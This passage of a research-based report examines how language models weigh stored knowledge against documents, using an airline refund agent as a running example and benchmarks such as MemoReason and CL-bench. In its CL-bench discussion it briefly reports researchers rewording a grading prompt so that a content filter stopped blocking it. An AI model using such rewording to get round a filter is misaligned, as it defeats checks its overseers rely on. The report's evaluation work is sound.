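| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so on nearly every question. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier researchers contradicted one another because they compared results from different situations. On this account, the document's quality predicts the outcome when the document is given alone, how well the model has learned the fact predicts it when the model has already committed to an answer, and the instruction predicts it when there is one.

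A subject's fame made a clear difference in the second situation. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the document for 95% of the least-known subjects but only 71% of the best-known ones. The 24-hour window for airline refunds is probably one of the better-known facts about refunds. An agent that answers a customer's opening question from memory ("you usually have 24 hours") and only then looks up the policy is therefore in the situation where models most often keep using old facts. Telling GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini "you said X" had much less effect than having them give the answer themselves.

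This is one independent researcher's work, and the figures have limitations. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the sentence often replaced a wrong guess rather than a stored fact. A quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the second condition supported neither answer, so its 53% overstates how firmly it held to its own. Most importantly, the document contained the answer word for word, so a model could score 100% by copying a name, whereas Yamin and colleagues' questions required it to combine the premise with something else.

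Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) study that difference in *Task Matters*. They first established what each model believed by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. Then they paired each belief with a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a rolling boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did. They used the same material in tasks that required different knowledge.

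When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question, it made hardly any difference to any of the six models tested whether the passage contradicted what the model believed. Contradictions hurt every model when it was told to answer using only the passage but the answer might need some paraphrase or inference. On this second task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one it agreed with.

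GPT-5.2 did even worse with the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Under both instructions, the model sometimes relied on the source it wasn't supposed to use.

GPT-5.5's 6% in the table above looks much better than this, and the newer model may account for some of the gap. The false statements GPT-5.5 was given were also easier to reject. Jeripity Venkata drew wrong answers at random from names of the right type, so in one case an Assyrian king was given as the father of a living American senator. Sun and colleagues instead took their plausible passages from data sets of real, sourced disagreements. Only Jeripity Venkata warned the model that the document might be wrong.

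Emphasizing a passage doesn't always make a model use it appropriately. Sun and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a passage made models rely on the passage more, which helped when it should decide the answer and hurt when it shouldn't. Repeating the passage helped as much or more, and did less harm on tasks that depended on the model's stored knowledge.

### When the document is the one that's wrong

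At the airline, the model should normally follow the policy over what it already knows. But policies can contain typing errors. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with a credible document that is mistaken. They used 86 exam questions in health, economics and psychology that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they generated a document arguing for a wrong answer.

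In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's answer more than half the time. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict, and the responses that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without mentioning a contradiction. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with public weights, the reasoning mentioned the conflict more often than the reply did, so a user who sees only the reply would sometimes miss it.

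Plausibility mattered here too. On realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least believable documents but only about a quarter of the most believable ones. If a clerk types 84 hours instead of 48, the airline's agent will probably apply the wrong number without telling anyone. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness supplies). A prompt asking the model to report surprising rules might lead it to flag more of them.

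Comparing these studies with Yamin and colleagues' results suggests a rough pattern. Models follow the context when they can copy the answer from it, the document is believable, and they haven't first been made to state their own view. Stored knowledge interferes when they have to reason from the new information, or when that information looks absurd or contradicts something very well known. The refund calculation requires reasoning and contradicts a well-known rule, but the amendment is believable and authoritative. The published results don't show whether a given model would apply the amendment correctly, so the airline has to test its own.

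### What happens inside the model

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so a head can copy "48" from the policy to the place where the model is composing its answer. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and hold much of what the model has memorised, so they can supply "24" without using the policy. Both contributions affect the choice of the next word, and the stronger one tends to determine it.

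Researchers have tested this explanation by altering the parts involved and observing the output. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), a replication study, confirmed that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of the false one in its context. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports similar results for a model that reads images. When an image contradicted the model's stored knowledge, adjusting selected heads raised the share of answers that matched that knowledge to 74%. Jeripity Venkata summarises work that attributes the context-ignoring error to copying heads that fail to retain what they have read and feed-forward layers that overwrite it with the memorised fact.

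However, the parts don't have fixed roles. Some researchers sort heads into "context heads" and "memory heads", but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Individual facts are also hard to locate. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a search for the neuron responsible for a piece of information, both by correlation and by switching neurons off. The two methods agreed in only one of five models. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes the most hopeful result for simple control, in which Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose between context and memory and found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. An airline that reaches its model over the internet can't adjust that direction, and doing so would favour one source in every case, while handling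 a refund requires both.

The mechanism also helps explain why the Eiffel Tower question is harder than the one about Spanish. The model has to work out "Paris" partway through its layers and have enough layers left to use it. Biran and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Yamin and colleagues, found that models answer two-step questions like this correctly mostly when they work out the middle step in the earlier layers. Writing down the middle step would ease the problem, because "Paris" would then be in the context, where attention heads can retrieve it.

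### How written reasoning brings out stored facts

Written reasoning helps even with questions that have no middle step. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions, with no documents to consult, to three models that can answer with or without reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). They sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was correct. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers that they almost never produced with it off. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, so the benefit came mainly from better recall.

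Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. More filler helped up to a point, but beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it made results worse.

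The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the gain over repeated attempts. For example, Gemini answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but correctly after listing the first nine.

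The facts that a model recalls this way may be false. On the same set of questions, reasoning that contained only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for reasoning with at least one false fact. On a second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since both could come from the same poor recall.

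None of these questions contradicted anything in the context, so the experiment covers only half of what the refund requires. Reasoning should make the model more likely to connect PDL with the Azores. It might equally lead the model to recall the old 24-hour rule, which would then be in the context as a false statement about this airline. GPT-5's scores on Yamin and colleagues' contradicting questions show that reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the new premise.

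### A four-item test for the airline

The airline can adapt the four kinds of context to its own policy. In every item below, the customer holds two basic economy tickets at $210 each, has no insurance and wants her money back. The policy includes the date of any change and the rule it replaces.

| The context | Policy in the context | Booking | Correct refund | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
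| reinforces | Old policy, 24 hours | Made 45 hours ago | $0 | Any refund: a misread policy or miscounted hours |
| adds | Old policy, plus full refunds on flights to the Azores this month | Made five days ago, to PDL | $420 | $0: missed the rule, or didn't connect PDL with the Azores |
| contradicts | Amended policy, 48 hours less $40 per passenger | Made 45 hours ago | $340 | $0: used the stored 24-hour rule. $420: missed the charge |
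| is irrelevant | Amended policy | Made three weeks ago; the airline has cancelled the flight | $420 | $340: applied the charge too widely |

The test should start with two questions that check what the model already knows, with no policy in the context. The first asks how long after booking passengers can usually cancel for a full refund. If the model doesn't say 24 hours, the third item doesn't contradict what it knows, so that item can't test how it handles a contradiction. The second asks where PDL is. A model that answers "the Azores" but refuses the refund in the second item knows the fact but failed to use it. If the model doesn't know the code, the booking record needs to spell out the destination.

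The first and third items differ only in the policy. A model that gets the first right but answers $0 to the third can count the hours but fails to apply the changed rule. If it gets the third right but charges $40 in the fourth, it has the same habit as the fine-tuned small transformers, and emphasizing the new rule would probably make the problem worse. These items all concern refunds, a subject the model has seen many times. Tests with invented material, such as *CL-bench* and *MemoReason* (2026), measure how well a model reasons when its stored knowledge offers little help.

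The airline should score each kind of item separately, as it does with its reliability target. Running each item once will reveal only gross faults, so the airline should write variants with different times, fares and destinations. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 correct answers in a row on contradicting items would put the failure rate on such items below about 5%. A test of that size is enough to reject a bad model but far too small to show that a model meets the 99.8% target.

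A short program should mark the answers by comparing dollar amounts. A second language model would be a risky judge because it may have learned the same old rule. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a judge, sometimes marked an answer wrong for agreeing with a document that contradicted GPT-4o's knowledge. A person should still read some replies to see whether they mention that the rule has changed. If none do, the airline can't rely on the tested model to notice a misprint.

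Another useful item would test how the model handles a customer's claim, because customers write part of the context too. The booking is 60 hours old, the amended policy applies, and the customer insists that the website promised her 72 hours. She is due nothing under the policy, so a model that offers her $340 is following the context without considering who wrote it.

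## Testing whether reasoning holds up on unfamiliar material

All four items in the airline's test concern refunds, and a model's training data probably includes thousands of refund policies. The model could pass partly because the items resemble that data. Its training would help less with a fare type that no other airline sells, or with a new procedure for refunding a group in which some travellers have already flown.

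One way to test reasoning on unfamiliar material is to ask about things that don't exist. One question in *MemoReason* asks how many years passed between two invented events, the liberation of a country called Velanthor and the founding of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The accompanying document dates them to 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small model with public weights, answered 9. That answer alone can't show whether the unfamiliar names caused the error, because the model might be just as bad at subtracting the dates of real events.

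In a paired test, the model answers two versions of the same question, one about real things and one about invented things. Both versions require the same reasoning and differ only in their names, numbers and dates. If accuracy is lower on the invented version, the difference estimates how much the model was relying on familiar material.

### From arithmetic problems to documents

Questions from published tests often end up in training data, so a model that gets them right may have seen them before. To test models on new questions, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 short arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new details (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). Other researchers have since found that models reason less accurately when the numbers in a problem lie far outside the usual range.

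An arithmetic problem of a few lines is very different from an airline's policy. An early attempt with longer texts, *CofCA* (also from 2024), compared real passages with invented ones but asked different questions about each. As *MemoReason* points out, the invented set might just have been harder.

*MemoReason*, written mostly by researchers at the bank BNP Paribas and Sorbonne University, applied the template method to whole documents. It used 100 texts on famous subjects, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. Each text also had ten versions with invented names, numbers and dates, so the 1,200 questions about real material yielded 12,000 about invented material.

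The replacements have to be consistent with each other. If a text reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and people must have realistic lifespans. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, which took about two hours per document. They had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

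A quarter of the questions only ask for a detail stated in the text. The rest require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. Within each type, a third of the questions have answers that change when the details change, a third have answers that stay the same, and a third can't be answered from the text, in which case the model should say so.

### How far accuracy fell

All nine models did worse on invented material when the question required reasoning and the answer depended on the changed details. The drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and each was too large to attribute to chance. OLMo 3 7B Instruct had the largest drop on a single type of question, 15.7 points on inference.

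The table's accuracy columns cover all the questions, but the two columns of drops cover only questions whose answers change. For the invented reasoning questions, the last column gives the share of wrong answers that matched the real-world answer.

| Model | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, invented | Drop, reasoning | Drop, finding a stated detail | Old answer among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
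| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 | 3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 | 9.3 | 1.0% |
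| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 7.8 | 6.0 | 2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on both kinds of material, but its reasoning held up no better than the others'. Its accuracy on arithmetic questions fell by 7.2 points, the largest drop of the nine models, although the margins of error overlap. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3.4 points because that average includes questions whose answers stay the same and questions the text can't answer, where its accuracy barely changed.

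For an airline with a reliability target, the relative increase in errors matters more than the drop in percentage points. Claude got 325 of the 3,000 invented reasoning questions with changed answers wrong, or about 11%. Its accuracy was 7.8 points higher on the real versions, so its error rate there was about 3%. Its error rate was therefore more than three times as high when the steps were the same and only the details were new.

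Claude was the only commercial model in the test, and every model was instructed to reply with only an answer. Models that reason before they answer still showed the gap between real and invented questions. OLMo 3 7B Think, which was trained to reason, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions but by only 12.6 on invented ones. GPT-OSS-20B's overall gap was 3.1 points with low reasoning effort and 4.4 with medium or high.

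### Why simple recall doesn't explain the drop

*MemoReason* found that no more than 3.2% of any model's errors on invented reasoning questions matched the old, real-world answer. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for why models do worse on invented documents than on real ones, which is that they skip the document and recall the answer. If they did, their wrong answers would be the real-world ones, just as an agent that relies on the 24-hour rule refuses a refund that the new rule allows.

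A text about Velanthor may give a model nothing to recall, so the researchers also tested four models, including Claude, on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Still, only 2.0% to 3.2% of the errors repeated the old answer. Documents whose names occurred more often in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think didn't show clearly larger drops.

Stored knowledge might still help indirectly, by letting a model correct a misreading of a real document when its answer conflicts with that knowledge. An invented document allows no such check. But if this were the whole explanation, accuracy should also fall on questions whose answers stay the same, because the surrounding names are just as unfamiliar. Only three of the nine models had a significant drop in accuracy on those questions.

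Some of the invented questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. A random number can be more awkward to work with than the round one it replaced, and a mistake in a replacement rule would spoil only the invented versions. The team reviewed every template, and in one audit it found and fixed problems in about 1.4% of the questions. These checks make it unlikely that faulty questions explain the whole drop, but they don't show that people would find both versions equally easy.

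GPT-OSS-120B lost nearly as much accuracy on questions that only required finding a stated detail as on those that required reasoning. For models like it, unfamiliar material seems to interfere with reading the document itself. Claude's difficulty seems to come mainly from reasoning, since its 3.1-point drop on the detail-finding questions could be chance.

Documents that mixed real and invented details were slightly harder than fully invented ones. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.7% with no details replaced to 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% with all of them replaced. Six of the seven models tested this way showed a similar recovery, but each was less than one point and could be noise. If the effect is real, knowledge conflict would explain it, because a partly changed document contains false claims about things the model knows. An amended refund policy also mixes familiar and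 changed details, so a test that uses only invented details could slightly understate the airline's problem.

### Learning a whole rule system

An agent may have to learn a set of rules unlike any it has seen, and *CL-bench* tests whether models can do this. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each of its 500 contexts, writing the material, the tasks and the marking criteria. Some contexts are entirely invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real material or cover subjects so new or obscure that models were unlikely to know them.

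Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the 1,899 tasks to ten models released in 2025, all with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The average was 17.2%.

One task gives the model documentation for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wants to send hazardous cargo by drone D-998 to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and asks the model to skip the safety checks using a function that isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the made-up function, but the workflow it offered instead omitted the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone or the destination. An airline's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it refused to waive a fee but then cancelled a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation.

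Performance depended heavily on the kind of rules. When models had to find and apply a provision in a legal or regulatory text, every model solved more than 29% of tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. These tasks are the closest match to applying a refund policy. Giving legal advice on a complicated situation was much harder. Most models solved fewer than 15% of tasks involving new mathematical systems. When models had to work out the rules from data or a simulated environment, they solved 11.8% of tasks on average.

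The models clearly weren't answering from memory. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the context. But *CL-bench* has no matching set of familiar tasks, so its low scores could be due as much to long documents and strict marking as to new knowledge. Dou and colleagues didn't test people either, so nobody knows what a careful human would score.

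Messier material produced even lower scores. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same group at Tencent and Fudan University, uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8%. GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% when it saw only the final question.

Models that read group conversations most often misjudged who had authority. In one Slack channel, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed the woman who had created the channel was in charge, although a colleague made the final decisions. An airline's AI agent that reads staff messages about a disputed refund could likewise act on a message from someone who can't approve the refund.

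The researchers sorted the failures in both tests by type. An answer can contain several types of error, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Error in failed answers | *CL-bench* | *CL-bench Life* |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55–66% | 35–45% |
| Used the context wrongly | 60–66% | 76–84% |
| Broke a formatting instruction | 33–46% | 11–16% |

"Ignored" here means that the answer left out a necessary fact or requirement. It doesn't imply that the model used stored knowledge instead, as the airline's agent does when it falls back on the 24-hour rule. On *CL-bench*, stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misused it about as often as weaker models did. Telling an agent to read the whole policy carefully would therefore address only part of the problem.

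These scores are already dated. *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) gives 28.1% as the best reported result on *CL-bench*. That result still uses GPT-5.1, with a method that has the model write a specification from the context before it answers, then check and repair its work. Newer models may do considerably better, although GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%, below its predecessor. Scores from different teams may also not be strictly comparable. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, report that OpenAI's content filter blocked large numbers of requests containing the official grading prompt. They changed the prompt's bracket style to avoid the filter, but couldn't guarantee that the grades would stay the same.

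### What a score of 23.7% means

To solve a task in *CL-bench*, an answer must meet all of its rubrics, which are yes-or-no requirements that the experts wrote. An answer that misses even one gets no credit. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average and as many as 114.

A model can score very low even when its answers are mostly right. If it met each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others, its score would be that probability raised to the power of the number of requirements, as in the formula for dependent steps. With 16.6 requirements, a model that met 92% of them would solve about 25% of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.1 did. At 90% it would solve 17%, the average of the ten models, and at 99% it would solve 85%.

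Requirements aren't independent, though. A model that misunderstands the drone documentation will probably fail several of them at once. In *CL-bench Life*, tasks have 13.2 requirements on average, and GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 19.3% of tasks. If requirements were independent, that score would imply that it met about 88% of them, and nearly all its answers would meet at least 60% of their requirements. Only about 77% did. More than half of the answers met at least 60% of their requirements but not all, and nearly a quarter met fewer than 60%.

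When failures cluster like this, the 92% figure for *CL-bench* is too high. Assuming every task had 16.6 requirements, GPT-5.1 would have met only 24% of all requirements if its failed answers met none, and 95% if each failed answer missed just one. The headline score would be the same in both cases, so a builder needs the results for individual requirements to know which is closer to the truth.

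Strict marking also magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied requirements would fail about 15% of perfect answers. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and when people checked 100 of its assessments, more than 90% were right. That is accurate enough to compare models, but some of the recorded failures may have been correct answers.

The requirements seem mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined 17,502 requirements that a correct answer must meet and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the context. Only 0.4% couldn't be derived from either, and the rest had too little text to judge.

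Whether all-or-nothing marking suits the airline depends on the requirements. If the agent refunds the right amount to the wrong card, it has failed, however many other steps it got right, but leaving the timeframe of 5 to 7 business days out of the refund message is a minor fault.

### Building a paired test from the airline's own policy

The airline can apply the same method to its refund policy. The old policy, which its agent already handles, serves as the familiar material, so the airline doesn't need an encyclopedia.

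1. Choose about 200 varied cases from closed refund requests, and mark the details that training may have made familiar, such as fare names, time limits and fees.

2. Write an invented twin for each case that requires the same steps. In the example below, both customers cancel with three hours to spare, both calculations cross one midnight, and the prices are equally round.

| | Familiar version | Invented version |
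|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 24 hours after booking | 30 hours after booking |
| Fare | Basic economy | Tarrow |
| Charge per passenger | $40 | $30 |
| Booking | Two passengers at $210 each, Monday 18:00 | Two passengers at $230 each, Monday 11:00 |
| Request | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 14:00 |
| Correct refund | $340 | $400 |

3. Keep any knowledge that the task depends on. If the policy has an exception for economy tickets, the invented version must state that Tarrow is an economy fare. Otherwise the model has to guess, and the drop in accuracy would measure a missing definition.

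4. Calculate the correct refunds with a short program that uses the same values as the templates. A person should check a sample, given how many of the drafts for *MemoReason* needed correction.

5. Ask a few members of staff to answer a mixed set of both versions. If they also do worse on the invented ones, the replacements have made the questions harder as well as less familiar.

6. Run the model on both versions and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose it gets 20 pairs right only in the familiar version and 6 right only in the invented one. The net drop is 14 in 200, or 7 points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 100 tests if the two versions were equally hard for the model. An airline that finds such a drop shouldn't assume that the agent's record under the old rules will carry over to new ones. Ten variants of one case shouldn't count as ten separate cases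 in this comparison, because a model that stumbles on one is likely to stumble on the others.

7. Add a third version that keeps the real policy and changes a single rule. This is closest to what happened last Friday, and the results for half-changed documents suggest that it could be at least as hard as the fully invented one.

8. Mark the essential requirements separately from the rest. For a refund, these are the right decision, the right amount, the right card and the customer's agreement before anything changes. An answer must meet all of them to pass. Record the pass rate for each one too, so that a low score points to something that the airline can fix.

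The airline should invent new names and numbers each time it tests a new model, because the old ones may be in the model's training data and therefore no longer unfamiliar.

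## Testing whether reasoning holds up over a long task

In every test so far, the model has answered a single question from a clean context. If a school party of nine wants refunds, two have already flown, and the organiser's messages arrive over an afternoon, the agent may need 150 steps. By the time it calculates the last refund, its context will hold dozens of look-ups, several corrections and perhaps a summary of the first hour in place of the full record.

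An error in the last refund has four likely causes. The context may be too long for the model to reason well. It may contain something misleading, such as a fare the agent miscalculated earlier. The job may have so many dependent steps that one of them was likely to go wrong. Or compaction may have deleted a fact the agent needed. These causes tend to occur together, because every step adds text and brings compaction closer. A builder still needs to tell them apart, because they don't all have the same fix. Shortening the record helps with length and distraction, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps and can delete a fact the agent needs.

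### Length by itself

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could usually solve and inserted filler between the facts and the question. They also asked two of the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find them. When filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

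That filler came from essays, which could have distracted the model, so the researchers tried blank spaces instead. In one problem, x1 was 100, x2 equaled x1, and x3 was x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces added, it wrote that x2 equals 100 and, a few lines later, that it didn't have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model, so that it could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short version. The facts and the question were still 30,000 positions apart. On a task that asked for the sum of three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. Distraction can't explain this drop. They link it to training, in which some positions occur more often than others.

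The larger commercial models held up much better than Llama 3.1 8B. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points on the four tasks, while Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and improved on one. The Claude results look unreliable because two tasks have identical figures. Length alone also had little effect on the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested. At this scale, then, length alone probably hurts a large model only slightly, but an agent that works for hours can accumulate far more than 30,000 tokens.

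*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same task came after a long history of other activity. The information the agents needed was still in the context. They mostly failed because they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. The length of the history or its content could have caused this.

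Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost in long contexts by having the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new context with only those facts. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a different test. The airline's harness could have the agent do this before each refund calculation, but the agent has to copy every relevant fact. If it leaves out the $40 charge, it will calculate a refund of $420.

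### Misleading material from earlier turns

Models can go wrong even in short conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks under three conditions. The model received the complete request at once, the same request as a list of pieces in one message, or one piece per turn from a simulated user. The list condition checked whether splitting the request lost any information. It evidently didn't, since models scored 95% as well on the list as on the original.

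When the pieces arrived one at a time, average performance was 39% lower than when the request arrived complete. One of the six tasks was to write the tool requests that a user's instruction called for, which is close to what the airline's agent does. The table shows four models' scores on this task.

| Model | Complete request | List in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
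| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

These conversations lasted only a few turns, so their length can't explain the drop in scores. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces also lowered scores. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the missing details arrived. Mainly, the models became less consistent. Over ten runs of the same task, the score of a good run fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

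Another condition shows how much the earlier turns hurt performance. After the piecemeal conversation, the simulated user repeated every detail in one message, so the model had the same information as in the list condition. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 with the list alone. The only difference between the repetition and list conditions was the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

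Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that models become less capable in these conversations. They attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what the user means and what the model thinks the user means, and report that a method aimed at this gap reduced the drop considerably in a range of models. If they are right, agents could prevent many of the errors by asking better questions. Asking helps under either explanation, because an agent that asks for missing details before calculating a refund avoids putting a wrong figure in its record.

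The newest models that Laban and Hayashi tested date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may do better. The problem probably remains, since GPT-5.2's own earlier answers also misled it in the examples above. An airline can check its model for the problem with little effort by taking 100 refund requests that the model handles correctly in one message and splitting each one across four messages.

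### How long searches end

An agent's record also fills with its own failed attempts. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching through web pages or a fixed collection of documents, which can take dozens of searches. They tested four large models with public weights, including Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, and sorted each run by how it ended:

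- The agent gave up without a clear answer.
- It gave an answer, but its reasoning admitted unresolved doubts.
- It gave an answer and appeared confident that it met every condition in the question.
- It reached the limit on turns or context and gave no answer.

In short runs, the agent tended to be confident in its wrong answers. As runs got longer, accuracy fell sharply, and more runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer it was unsure of, long before it had used up its context. Harder questions also take longer, which would produce the same pattern even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore ran each question five times and looked separately at the questions the model usually got right. Failed runs on these questions often ended in one of the same two ways, so the agent was abandoning searches it could have completed.

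They also counted the steps in which an agent repeated failed attempts or made no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more of these steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. Telling the agent to continue made almost no difference. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the share of inconclusive endings fell from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Changing the context had a much larger effect. The table shows four approaches with Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The column for confident wrong answers is 100% minus the other outcomes.

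| Treatment of the record | Correct | Gave up, or doubtful and wrong | No answer | Confident and wrong | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 22 |
| Summarised at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 13.0% | 58 |
| Only the latest tool results kept | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 18.2% | 41 |
| Subtasks given to separate agents, which return summaries | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 9.2% | 57 |

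Summarising almost eliminated inconclusive endings, but most of those runs hit the 100-turn limit instead. Correct answers rose by about 12 points and unfinished runs by 38. Keeping only the latest results also raised the share of confident wrong answers. These would worry an airline more than abandoned requests, because staff can take over an abandoned request.

Some of the improvement came from extra tool calls, since every treatment in the table used about two to three times as many. Running several separate searches and voting on the answer also helped, without changing any record. When both approaches used the same number of tool calls, the best treatment of the record beat repeated searching on the two benchmarks where inconclusive endings were common, but not on the third. A cleaner record therefore seems to have helped beyond the effect of the extra tool calls.

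The best method depended on the model. Across the three benchmarks, separate agents gave Qwen3.5 its highest accuracy but were the least effective of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, which did best with summaries. A builder who copies another company's method but uses a different model may get the opposite result. The findings also may not apply to tasks such as refunds, where nearly every entry matters, because the benchmarks tested searches, where one good result can make up for twenty useless ones.

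### Steps or length?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. Three of the four tasks gave the model a series of operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. Mittal kept the operations the same and changed how the model received them. In one version, they arrived one per turn, with the full history. Another kept only a carried-over state and the most recent turns, and a third put every operation in a single message.

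Shortening the history made the decline steeper. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success (successes per failure) by 36% with the full history and by 50% with the shortened one. With everything in one message, the cut was 33%, and the difference from the full-history figure could be due to chance. The full history also gave the best results at every number of steps. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

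The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the shortened version both reduced the context and removed the agent's own earlier work. If losing that work did more harm than the shorter context did good, the result would look the same. To test length alone, Mittal would have had to remove only material the agent didn't need. The result is still a useful warning against cutting a record at a fixed number of turns.

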